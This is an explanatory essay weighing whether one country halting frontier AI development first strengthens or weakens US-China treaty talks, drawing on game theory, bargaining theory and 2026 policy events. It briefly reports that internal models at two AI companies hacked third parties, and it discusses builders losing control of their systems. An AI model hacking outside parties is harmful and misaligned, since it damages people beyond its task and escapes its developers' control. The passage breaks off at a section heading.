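# Whether unilateral AI restraint strengthens or weakens bargaining for a treaty

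## What it means to halt first, and where talks stand

Unilateral AI restraint is a limit that a country or company puts on its own AI development without a matching obligation on its rivals. It comes up mostly in debates about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Some people who fear superintelligence want a treaty to stop its development. Such a treaty would need at least the United States and China, the two main powers in frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time). Their governments have only begun to talk about AI, so some proposals call for one country to restrain its own industry before negotiating. Supporters of a treaty disagree about whether restraint by one country first would help to secure it.

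Critics hold that a country which halts first has nothing left to trade, because its rivals get the halt they wanted without giving anything up. They can keep building, close the gap, and either negotiate later as the stronger party or stay away. On this view, the leader's active programme gives other countries a reason to negotiate, so the leader should halt it only if they halt theirs in return.

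Supporters of halting first think that rivals race largely because they expect everyone else to race, and that speeches will not change that. They argue that a real halt requires sacrifice, which gives other governments a reason to believe it. It would also prove that a halt can work in practice, and it might change what other states are willing to accept for themselves. A third position combines elements of both views, favouring small first steps that continue only if the other side reciprocates.

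### Five things that go by the same name

People disagree partly because they have different acts in mind. A legal halt is a law or order that forbids the development of more capable frontier AI. It binds every developer in the country, and ending it takes another public act. A slowdown lets development continue at a lower rate, which is much harder to define. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, point out that the industry would first have to agree on what "paced" development is. It could mean a threshold of capability, a limit on computing power, or a different split of resources between running today's models and building the next ones. Without a standard, a rival cannot tell a deliberate slowdown from ordinary slow progress. A company's delay is narrower still, because one developer postpones a single training run or release on its own authority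 and can resume whenever it likes.

The other two are halts that can end on terms set in advance. A halt with an end date sets the leader back less, but a rival can wait for the date or use the time to catch up. A halt that lapses if rivals do not follow requires someone to decide what counts as following and to be able to see whether it is happening.

By early December 2026 no government appears to have adopted a halt of any of these kinds, or a deliberate slowdown of AI development. The closest measures are American limits on releasing models. An executive order that President Trump signed in June asks developers to submit their most capable models voluntarily for government review, up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. In practice the administration has gone further, with what Center for American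 Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) describes as a secret, de facto licensing system. Washington applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, which took them off the market for weeks, and it got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. This is a modest form of unilateral restraint, since it holds back American models but exempts Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download. It does not stop anyone from training a better model in the meantime.

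Companies have done more than governments, though their pauses and slowdowns are voluntary and reversible. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that internal models had hacked third parties. Both paused training on their new models, then largely restarted after strengthening their safeguards, as the Center for American Progress recounts. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown, and Sam Altman scaled back development at OpenAI. Amodei warned in the same announcement that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

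### Two games

Game theory helps explain why intelligent people reach opposite conclusions about halting first. Suppose two countries can each hold back or race. In the assurance game, a country gets 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 0 if it alone holds back. Each cell below lists the leader's payoff first and the rival's second.

| Assurance game | Rival holds back | Rival races |
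|---|---|---|
| Leader holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Leader races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the rival expects the leader to hold back, it gets 4 by matching the restraint and 3 by racing alone, so it holds back too. If it expects the leader to race, it gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing, so it races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable. The countries can end up racing even though neither wants to, solely because each expects the other to race.

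The prisoner's dilemma changes a single number. Racing alone now pays 5.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| Leader races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

A rival that expects restraint now gets 4 from restraint and 5 from racing, so it races. A rival that expects racing still gets 0 from restraint and 2 from racing. Racing is the better choice whatever the other side does, so if the leader halts, it gets 0 and the rival gets 5.

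The numbers are made up, but they allow a rough test of how confident a country must be that the other side will hold back before it should do the same. If the country thinks the probability of that is p, then in the assurance game holding back is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = p + 2. Holding back is better once p is above two thirds. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth 3p + 2, which is more than 4p for every possible value of p, so racing is better however confident the country is.

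Now suppose the leader moves first, in full view, without knowing which kind of rival it faces. If the rival has the assurance payoffs with probability q, halting brings the leader 4q on average, because it gets 4 if the rival matches the halt and 0 if the rival exploits it. Racing always brings 2, because either kind of rival races if the leader does. With these payoffs, the leader should halt first if it thinks the rival is more likely than not to prefer matching to winning alone. If the halt lapses quickly, the leader can be less optimistic and still halt, because a wrong guess loses it only the time before it starts again.

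Whether a government values racing alone at 3 or 5 depends mostly on how dangerous it thinks the technology is. Racing alone is worth a 5 if winning brings lasting military and economic dominance, but it is worth less than a joint stop if the winner has a fair chance of losing control of what it has built. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries have an interest in avoiding a catastrophe but have also professed the value of AI for global competition, a description that fits either table.

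On September 8, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who handles the AI talks for Washington, made the best-known official remark on the subject: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." A player in the assurance game who expects the other side to race would say this, but so would a player in the prisoner's dilemma who prefers to race anyway and wants to blame the other side. The Center for American Progress saw the same ambiguity. On its optimistic reading, Chinese cooperation could change the American calculation, and on its pessimistic reading, it would change nothing. It also argued that serious talks require mutual self-interest but not mutual trust. That may be true of talks, but even in the assurance game, holding back requires two-to-one confidence that the other side will do the same.

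In bargaining theory, a party's no-deal payoff is what it can expect if negotiations fail. In the tables, this is 2 for each country while both race, so both would prefer a treaty worth 4. If the leader halts unconditionally, a rival with the second set of payoffs gets 5 without a treaty and 4 with one, so, as critics argue, it has no reason to sign. A rival with the first set would hold back with or without a treaty.

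A commitment problem arises when a deal fails because one side would gain by breaking it later and cannot credibly promise not to. In the prisoner's dilemma, both countries prefer the 4 they each get from a deal to the 2 they each get without one, but both know that the other could get 5 by breaking it. Inspections and penalties help if they reduce the payoff for breaking the deal to below 4.

A costly signal is an act that conveys intentions because a party with other intentions would be less willing to do it. Agreeing to a telephone line requires little sacrifice, so a government set on racing would agree to it as readily as one that hopes to stop. A government set on racing would be less willing to shut down the most advanced AI projects in the world, and supporters of halting first rely heavily on this difference. The signal reveals the sender's intentions, but it changes the receiver's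 behaviour only if the receiver was racing out of fear.

Both tables assume that the two countries are equals and that each chooses once. In reality, one leads the other, and both can change course every month. If the leader halts and the follower keeps racing, the follower may need a long time to overtake it.

### Where the United States and China stand

The United States leads China, but the size of its lead is less clear. Trump says "by a lot". In November Bessent said China's home-made chips were "probably many years behind", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The best chip Chinese buyers can get under licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200. Neither man gave a figure for the gap in models, which may well be smaller than the gap in chips. The gap in models matters more for how long a leader that halted would stay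 ahead. Chinese companies keep releasing open-weight models such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, and White House officials accuse them of distillation, which means training their systems on the output of American ones.

The autumn's AI talks grew out of a May summit in Beijing between Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping. Shortly before the talks began, China's state broadcaster published a post that many observers took to be Beijing's conditions. According to the Center for American Progress, the first was that genuine security threats be distinguished from mere technological competition. The second was that the United States must prove that any rules bind its own companies before asking China to restrict the release of models. This second condition comes close to asking the leader to go first, although in oversight and disclosure rather than in a halt. Other Chinese statements offered less support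 for the case for halting first. Asia Times (2026) reported that state media and commentators attributed Washington's interest in talks to fear that China was gaining the upper hand.

Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington. China's commerce ministry called it the countries' first dialogue on AI, and Bessent said the US had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, compares the talks with the two presidents' public statements. On September 24 Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic at the summit, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China wanted the same. Hours later Xi stood next to Trump and spoke of a joint responsibility to keep AI under human control.

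The White House published the summit's results late on September 25. The two countries would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Trump's preferred name for AI) on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November. They would also open a communication channel for incidents, which some people compared to the Cold War "red telephone". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for a call and what each side would have to tell the other. The Chinese State Council confirmed both items the next day in nearly the same words, but kept the term "AI". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, and neither passage contains a limit on development or a definition of the threats that might justify one. The Center for American Progress had asked for such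 a definition and for a presidential statement on pacing. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs in the summit, though analysts valued the working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

Trump then spent several days ruling out anything larger. On September 26 he told reporters that the country "is not going to be putting on brakes". *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes his reason for keeping China at a distance: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." On September 29, KSL reported, he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese competitors. That afternoon he met the heads of the big AI companies at the White House. *Trump avviser KI-samarbeid* (Gillund, 2026) reported that he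 afterwards rejected both a slowdown and cooperation with China on safety. By October 2 he had announced a voluntary accord, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with the leaders of six American technology companies.

If Trump means what he says, he values the lead itself and is playing the second game, so a Chinese offer to stop might not tempt him. China has made no such offer, and its foreign ministry dismissed the September calls for a slowdown as fearmongering.

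The incident channel survived all this, perhaps because it leaves both sides free to develop AI as fast as they like. In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he also expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the purpose is to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plan includes no commitment to slow down.

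Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. According to Bessent, they agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. This limits how both militaries use AI but doesn't restrict the development of more capable systems. Castillo and Kurtenbach (2026) reported in *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* that Trump also vowed at the summit to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate the technology. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers. The presidents' fourth meeting of the year is due in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs are the main unfinished business from Shenzhen.

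## The case that halting first gives away leverage

A week after Bessent ruled out a pause, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium on AI development would mean losing the edge to China, as quoted by Qi (2026) in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*. Johnson was objecting to any halt, but the argument about leverage is narrower, and many who make it want a treaty. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who worked on AI policy, wrote in Townhall (2026) that the first US-China dialogue on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, "produced nothing because there was no leverage." He added that Washington now had some, and he wanted to use it to seek two modest steps, a joint sentence acknowledging shared AI risk and a designated official on each side to work on coordination.

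In the strongest version of the argument, a halt gives the rival something it would otherwise have to make concessions to get, and also shows that the leader won't race even if the rival does, so the rival has less to fear from racing. If the talks then fail, the leader is worse off than if it had never halted, because it has used up months of its lead that could have gone to safety work or to a pause when its systems were most dangerous. Some critics contrast this with nuclear disarmament, where a country can scrap part of its arsenal as a gesture and still deter an attack with the rest, while a leader that halts AI development puts its whole lead at risk.

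An alternative to Beall's account is that the Geneva talks failed because only one side took extreme risks seriously. If so, more leverage would not have made them succeed. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign-policy think tank, stresses that China has since begun to invest more in AI safety. Shanghai AI Lab now runs its own evaluations for extreme risks, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said its results resembled his company's.

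### How the no-deal payoffs set the terms

John Nash gave bargaining theory its standard solution in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). He asked how two rational parties would divide a gain they can get only by agreeing. His division wastes nothing and treats identical parties alike. Rescaling either party's payoffs does not change it, and neither does removing options the parties would not have chosen. Nash proved that the only division that meets all these conditions is the one that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their no-deal payoffs. When the parties can divide the value freely, each side gets its no-deal payoff plus half the surplus (the value of the deal minus both no-deal payoffs).

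Suppose a treaty is worth 10 in total. If both countries race when talks fail, the leader can expect 3 and the follower 2. The treaty creates a surplus of 5, and splitting it equally gives the leader 3 + 2.5 = 5.5 and the follower 2 + 2.5 = 4.5. The table adds two cases in which the leader has already halted.

| If talks fail | No-deal payoffs (leader, follower) | Surplus | Treaty shares (leader, follower) |
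|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 3, 2 | 5 | 5.5, 4.5 |
| Leader has halted; follower gains by racing alone | 1, 5 | 4 | 3, 7 |
| Leader has halted; follower fears racing alone | 1, 2 | 7 | 4.5, 5.5 |

The leader's share equals 5 plus half the difference between its own no-deal payoff and the follower's. In the second case it loses 2.5 points, 1 because its own no-deal payoff is lower and 1.5 because the follower's is higher. If the follower's no-deal payoff rises above 9, the two no-deal payoffs total more than 10 and no treaty is possible. Even below 9, a smaller surplus makes failure more likely, because neither government knows exactly what the other would accept and a mistaken demand is more likely to exceed it.

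The third case supports the critics less. The leader's share still falls by 1 point, but the surplus from a treaty grows from 5 to 7, so a halt can reduce the leader's share and still make a deal easier to reach. If the follower depended so heavily on copying the leader that a halt cut the follower's no-deal payoff to 0, the leader would get its full 5.5 again.

Whether the easier deal is worth the smaller share depends on the odds of a treaty. Suppose the leader thinks a treaty has a 30% chance if it keeps racing. Racing is then worth 0.3 × 5.5 + 0.7 × 3 = 3.75. In the third case, halting is worth 4.5 with a treaty and 1 without, so the chance of a treaty must rise to about 79% for halting to match racing. In the second case, halting is worth only 3 even if a treaty is certain, so racing is still better. This is the critics' best argument, since few people believe one country's halt would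 raise the chance of a treaty from 30% to nearly 80%.

The result depends heavily on valuing a race without a treaty at 3. A government that expects a race to end in disaster might value it at 0. Its treaty share would also fall to 4, so racing would be worth only 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. If the government still values a halt without a treaty at 1, halting in the third case is better once a treaty has a 6% chance. The critics' argument is much weaker for a leader that doesn't expect to come through the race reasonably well.

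### Stalling and walking out

Nash left open what counts as the no-deal payoff. Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky addressed this in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (1986), using a model in which two parties take turns making offers and both lose from delay. The deal they reach depends on how each side fares while the talks continue. An outside option, which a party can take only by leaving for good, affects the deal only if it is worth more than the party would get by staying, because otherwise the threat to leave is not credible. If it is worth more, the other side has to match it but need not offer anything extra. Economists call this the outside-option principle.

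The principle can reduce how much the leader loses by halting. In the second case above, the follower races alone while its diplomats talk, so its payoff of 5 from racing counts in full and it gets 7 from the deal. Now suppose it can gain from racing alone only by abandoning the talks, perhaps because catching up takes years and the talks take months. Until it walks out, the payoffs stay at 3 for the leader and 2 for the follower, which would give the follower 4.5 in a deal. If walking out is worth 4 to the follower, it still gets 4.5. If walking out is worth 5, the leader has to offer 5 and keeps 5 for itself, so it loses half a point by halting instead of 2.5.

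A leader that halts has more to fear from a follower that stalls than from one that quits the talks. A promise to hold back for as long as negotiations continue is especially weak, because the follower gains by negotiating indefinitely and never signing. If the leader will resume on a fixed date unless the follower has also stopped, the follower gains much less by stalling.

### When power shifts too fast for a deal

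The examples so far assume that a treaty, once signed, holds. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why it might not. A rising state can promise to be generous later, but by then it will have the power to demand more. The declining state knows this and may prefer to fight while it is still ahead, even though both would do better with a deal. Fearon saw the same problem in bargaining over sources of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because the Finns feared he would use them to press for more. Frontier AI resembles those islands because a concession in one round of talks can weaken a country in the next.

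*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) attributes such bargaining breakdowns to large, fast shifts in power. In a simple example, a leader and a follower have 10 points to divide under a treaty in each of two periods. If the leader races now, it gets 13 points in total, the follower gets 4, and 3 are lost to the race. If the leader halts, the follower becomes so strong that the leader gets only 2 points in the second period. Even if the follower offers all 10 first-period points, the leader gets only 12 in total. The follower would also promise part of its second-period share, but nothing would hold it to that promise, so the leader races and 3 points are lost. If power shifted more slowly and the leader could still expect 4 points in the second period, halting could bring it up to 14, and a deal would be possible.

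Fearon and Powell's reasoning counts against halting first only if the balance of power would shift faster with a halt than without one. It supports the critics if a halt makes the leader the declining power. But a race can also shift power quickly. If the leader's advantage grows the longer it races, the follower is the declining power and has little reason to believe that the leader will share anything after winning. A halt would then slow the shift that makes agreement difficult.

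### What happened when countries cut pollution first

Economists have studied a similar problem in environmental talks. In *Global Environmental Problems* (1991), Michael Hoel modelled two countries that share a pollutant. One of them cuts its emissions further than its own costs and benefits justify, hoping to set a good example. *Unilateral actions* (Brandt, 2003) explains why the other country then cuts less. Each extra tonne of reduction brings less benefit than the last and costs more to achieve, so when one country cuts more, the other has less to gain from its own cuts. If the other country offsets a quarter of any cut, for example, a reduction of 100 tonnes lowers total emissions by 75 tonnes.

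If the countries only react to each other, total emissions still fall, because in this model the rival never offsets the whole cut. But emissions can rise if the two then negotiate. The first country's commitment has improved the rival's no-deal payoff and weakened its own, so the rival can hold out for an agreement that requires less of it. Total emissions rise if the rival's negotiated cut shrinks by more than the first country's cut has grown. For example, if the first country commits to cutting an extra 10 tonnes and the rival then bargains its own cut down by 15, the world emits 5 tonnes more than it would have without the commitment. Zagonari (1998), in *International Pollution Problems*, later extended Hoel's analysis to a game that unfolds over time. Brandt summarizes this line of work by saying that "leadership of this kind is seldom rewarded".

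Hoel's result may not carry over to AI. In his model, one country's emissions cut makes the other's less necessary. If superintelligence is dangerous whoever builds it, an American halt would not make a Chinese project safer for China, except perhaps by letting it proceed more slowly. The assurance game reverses Hoel's assumption, because restraint by one side makes restraint more attractive to the other.

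Brandt also found that going first works when costs are similar everywhere, a country has learned privately that cutting emissions is cheap, and nobody can verify a mere announcement. By making cuts, the country reveals what it knows, and others cut more in response. But the country that goes first is the one that expects the most from the others, so it has probably overestimated their response. Brandt compares this to the winner's curse in auctions. A government considering a halt to AI development because it expects China to follow should discount its optimism for the same reason.

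In the late 1970s the United States banned chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer, from non-essential aerosol sprays. Its share of global emissions fell from about half to roughly a fifth. Gladwin, Ugelow and Walter warned soon afterwards that this had given the rest of the world a "free ride" and "may have seriously eroded its bargaining leverage". They had a point about the incentives, since other countries now caused most of the remaining damage. Yet governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs in 1987, so whatever leverage the Americans lost was not essential to a treaty. The ban also gave up less than an AI halt would, since it covered only non-essential sprays, while a halt would stop the most valuable work that AI companies do.

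Countries can also do harm by protecting their leverage. *Regional Initiatives and the Cost of Delaying Binding Climate Change Agreements* (Beccherle and Tirole, 2010) models two regions that choose their policies in one period and negotiate in the next. Each has a reason to choose dirtier policies in the first period than it otherwise would. A region with lax rules would pollute more if talks failed, which leaves the other worse off if there is no agreement and lets the lax region claim more of the surplus from a deal. Beccherle and Tirole call this the brinkmanship effect and find it strongest in regions with a lot of bargaining power.

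A leader that bargains well has the most to lose by raising the follower's no-deal payoff. In the Nash example, if the leader can claim 80% of the surplus instead of half, it loses 2.4 points when that payoff rises by 3. If it can claim only 20%, it loses 0.6 points.

But when both regions behave this way, the eventual agreement starts from a worse position. Beccherle and Tirole show that emissions in the second period always exceed what an immediate agreement would have produced, and can even exceed what they would have been if nobody had planned to negotiate. They advise countries that can't yet reach an ambitious treaty to agree at least to limit moves that increase their bargaining power, such as handing out future pollution permits. The equivalent danger in AI is that two governments build up their programmes to trade them away and then find them harder to stop. American and Soviet negotiators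 faced this difficulty in the SALT and INF talks on nuclear missiles.

### Throttling as a substitute for racing

A leader can bargain with more than an active AI programme. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib start from the premise that China will not accept a deal on pacing that leaves it in second place for good. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. Neither is a natural advocate of racing. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), they called international collaboration the rational American response to Chinese advances.

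Computing power is the most obvious thing to limit, and Washington already restricts China's access to advanced chips, including rented ones. If tighter limits cut the follower's no-deal payoff from 2 to 0 while both countries race, the leader's share would rise from 5.5 to 6.5 and the surplus from 5 to 7. The limits would matter even more after a halt. If they reduced the follower's gain from racing alone from 5 to 2, the leader would get 4.5 instead of 3, the same as if the follower were afraid to race alone. A country that stops its own development but keeps its chip controls therefore still has something to trade, and the critics' claim that it has nothing left is true only of a leader that gives up both.

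It is less certain what concessions these controls could win. Threatening to restrict chips can win concessions only if Washington is also willing to relax the restrictions in return, and many supporters of the controls are not. The Carnegie Endowment rejects any "chips for safety" deal, in which the United States would ease export controls in exchange for Chinese safety commitments. It also considers a grand bargain to end the competition neither realistic nor desirable. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, describes American policy as torn between a transactional approach to China and strict enforcement, with a middle path more likely than either. Under a middle path, the controls could put too little pressure on Beijing and still be too entrenched for Washington to offer to lift them.

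China may also refuse a deal whatever the terms. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* accepts that the two countries' 2024 statement on keeping nuclear decisions in human hands was sensible, but doubts that it is a template for agreements that would constrain China's AI development. It points out that American and Soviet nuclear talks achieved nothing of substance until the Cuban Missile Crisis. Within nine months of the crisis, the two governments had signed agreements on a hotline and a limited test ban. Chinese leaders have had no comparable scare. If fear made those agreements possible, pressure alone may not be enough to secure one on AI.

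Goldstein and Salib's premise that China will not accept second place also creates a problem for the critics. A treaty signed while the leader is far ahead might lock in that ranking. The leader could let the follower catch up to a common ceiling under the treaty, or halt first and let the gap close before signing. The leader does better with the first option because it gets something in return for giving up its lead.

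### Is pausing ever the better choice?

Some opponents of a pause make the much stronger claim that pausing is a dominated strategy, meaning that some alternative does at least as well whatever the other side does, and better in at least one case. Holding back is dominated in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the assurance game, where a country does better to hold back if its rival does. So anyone who makes this claim is assuming that a government would rather win alone than stop together.

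Even in the prisoner's dilemma, countries can sustain mutual restraint if they play repeatedly and each threatens to race forever once the other cheats. Opponents reply that superintelligence could end the repetition, because whoever builds it first might become too powerful to punish before anyone noticed the cheating. How much this weakens restraint depends on the chance and value of winning. Suppose each country values the next round at 90% of the present one, restraint is worth 4 a round, and a cheat has probability *w* of winning outright. Cheating brings 5 at first, then 5 a round for good if it succeeds and 2 a round if it fails, for a discounted average of 0.5 + 0.9 × (5*w* + 2(1 − *w*)). Restraint is better as long as *w* stays below about 63%. If permanent victory is worth 20 a round, the limit falls to about 10%. A decisive prize therefore makes a treaty far more fragile and good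 monitoring correspondingly more valuable, but restraint can still be rational in some cases.

The claim that pausing is always a mistake, if fully true, would apply to a mutual pause as much as to a halt by one country. No treaty could hold, so there would be no point in saving leverage to negotiate one. Critics who want the leader to save its leverage for a treaty therefore can't also make this claim.

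Opponents also appeal to minimax regret, a rule for choosing when nobody can estimate the probabilities. An action's regret is how far its payoff falls short of the best available choice, and the rule is to pick the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. This favours racing even in the assurance game. A country that holds back while its rival races gets 0 when racing would have given it 2, a regret of 2. A country that races while its rival holds back gets 3 when holding back would have given it 4, a regret of 1.

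These numbers leave out the possibility that the winner loses control of its system. If that would leave everyone with −10, whoever built the system, a country that races when its rival would have held back might end up with −10 instead of 4, a regret of 14. The worst regret from holding back is still 2, because if the rival builds an uncontrollable system, racing would not have helped. Holding back is therefore the minimax-regret choice.

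## The case that halting first builds trust

The calculations so far assume that each country knows what the other wants. In practice the follower has to guess whether the leader would keep a treaty or use it to pull further ahead, and its best evidence is what the leader does. A government that asks others to stop while its own companies train more capable models is asking them to take a risk it won't take itself. Making that request requires no sacrifice, so a government that only wanted to slow its rivals would make it too. Supporters of halting first conclude that the leader has to give something up before anyone will believe it. Beijing's apparent condition for the autumn talks, that Washington prove its rules bind American companies before asking China for restrictions, looks like a demand for this kind of evidence.

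*Please don't win the AI race*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the United States is best placed to begin because it is ahead. It says that American "proactive, credible commitments towards the moratorium" would remove China's reason to hurry by proving that no American superintelligence was on the way. But the essay also assumes that China's alternative to a moratorium would be nuclear war, so its prediction about China doesn't rest on trust alone. Many people who want a pause don't want one country to go first. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the supporter of a pause protests that "almost nobody wants a unilateral pause" and quotes the campaign group Pause AI, which asks for a treaty that China would also sign.

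### Binding oneself to a demand or to a concession

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling explained how a party can gain by giving up its own freedom to act: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay $16,000. Refusing to pay more achieves little if the seller knows the buyer would eventually give in. But if the buyer makes an enforceable bet with someone else that forfeits $5,000 if the buyer pays more than $16,000, any higher price would cost the buyer more than the house is worth. The seller can then only take the offer or leave it.

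This buyer is committed to holding out for a demand, as are the parties in most of Schelling's examples. Union leaders stir up their members until the leaders could not accept a low wage offer even if they wanted to. American negotiators bargain under a law that Congress will not reconvene in time to change. The equivalent in AI would be a law that kept American development going until China signed a treaty, so Schelling's best-known argument helps the critics at least as much as the supporters. Schelling also warned that a concession can look like capitulation and make the opponent doubt the conceding party's next commitment too.

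A country that halts first binds itself to a concession, which Schelling discussed separately, under the heading of promises. Textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's legal privileges. A company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign contracts, because nobody could hold it to its promises. Much later, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that ancient enemies made their promises believable by exchanging hostages, drinking wine from the same glass and arranging marriages between their families.

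Whether a leader gains by binding itself to a halt depends on the follower's payoffs. A follower with the assurance payoffs matches the halt, while one with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs races. Schelling analyzed a game of the prisoner's dilemma type and found that one party can safely move first only if the other can commit itself to abstain. Against a follower with these payoffs, the leader needs the follower's commitment to halt rather than its own.

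### How far a halt should change the follower's mind

Few halts would bind a leader completely, so even a follower with the assurance payoffs has to judge whether the leader will stay stopped. A leader is trustworthy here if it would keep its halt once the follower had halted too, and untrustworthy if it would then resume and try to win. As in the original game, the follower holds back only if it thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that the leader is trustworthy.

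Suppose the follower initially puts the probability that the leader is trustworthy at one half. It believes that a trustworthy leader always halts first and that an untrustworthy one does so half the time, as a trick. Out of 100 such leaders, all 50 trustworthy ones halt, and so do 25 of the 50 untrustworthy ones. Since 50 of these 75 halts are sincere, a halt raises the follower's estimate to two thirds. If halting sacrifices so little that every untrustworthy leader does it too, only 50 of the 100 halts are sincere, and the estimate stays at one half.

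| Untrustworthy leaders that halt first | Follower's estimate after a halt | Follower's best choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | Hold back |
| A quarter | 80% | Hold back |
| Half | 67% | Either |
| Three quarters | 57% | Race |
| All | 50% | Race |

A more suspicious follower needs stronger evidence. If it starts out believing there is a one-in-five chance that the leader is trustworthy, a halt raises that estimate to two thirds only if at most one in eight untrustworthy leaders would halt.

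The same arithmetic qualifies the claim that nobody believes a state that races. Racing proves that a leader is untrustworthy, and its speeches worthless, only if trustworthy leaders always halt first. But a trustworthy leader may race because it fears the follower. Suppose that only 10% of trustworthy leaders and 5% of untrustworthy ones ever halt first. A halt still raises the estimated chance that the leader is trustworthy from one half to two thirds, while racing lowers it only to about 49%. No government has halted yet, which suggests that these low rates are closer to reality. American racing may then be only weak evidence of bad intentions, even if an American halt would be strong evidence of good ones.

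### What the halt has to cost

How often an untrustworthy leader would fake a halt depends on how much the leader would lose by halting. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways leaders can make their intentions believable. They can sink costs by paying for something in advance, such as mobilising troops. They can also tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they break their word, usually because voters would punish them. The revenue that AI companies lose during a halt is a sunk cost, and a president ties his hands by staking his reputation on keeping the halt.

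Sunk costs alone are poor evidence that a leader is trustworthy. Suppose that a convincing halt would get the follower to stop. A trustworthy leader then gains 2, because a joint halt is worth 4 to it and a joint race is worth 2. An untrustworthy leader gains 3, because it can resume once the follower has stopped and get 5 instead of 2. It will therefore accept a larger loss than the trustworthy leader to win the follower's confidence, and any sunk cost high enough to deter it will also deter the trustworthy leader. A halt distinguishes the two only if it hurts the untrustworthy leader more, for example by using up the lead it would need to win alone.

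Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that trustworthy countries can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, describe a version of Kydd's model in which two countries meet twice, neither knowing whether the other is trustworthy. If little is at stake the first time, untrustworthy countries cooperate so that they can exploit their partner later. If too much is at stake, even trustworthy countries are afraid to cooperate. In between, only trustworthy countries cooperate, which lets them recognise each other. In the model, this middle range exists however suspicious the two countries are at the start, though a more suspicious pair has to begin with smaller stakes.

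That optimistic result depends on the payoffs. In Yoder and Haynes's version, an untrustworthy country gains as much by winning alone as a trustworthy one gains by cooperating. In the assurance game and the prisoner's dilemma used here, winning alone is worth 5 and cooperation is worth 4. If both countries start with an estimate of 50%, the first meeting has to matter at least as much as the second, but no more than twice as much, to separate trustworthy countries from untrustworthy ones. If they start below about 29%, no level of stakes separates them.

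Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, mostly undergraduates, who played for up to a dollar in the second round. About half the players had trustworthy preferences. When the first round was worth a fifth of the second, these players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves, so cooperation revealed little about who was trustworthy. When the first round was worth twice the second, they made nearly 85%. Costlier signals were therefore more informative, as Kydd predicted.

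But they worked less often than the model implied. Even when initial trust was high and the stakes were in the best range, both players in a trustworthy pair cooperated in the second round only 54% of the time. When initial trust was low, 60% to 80% of these pairs failed to do so even at medium stakes. Many players were more suspicious than they had reason to be, and earned less as a result. In one high-trust version of the game, trustworthy players who cooperated first could expect to earn 91 cents, against 65 cents for those who didn't. Students playing for small sums may behave differently from governments. Still, Yoder and Haynes had chosen conditions that favoured cooperation, and the United States and China are starting from much less trust.

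### A promise not to use a decisive lead

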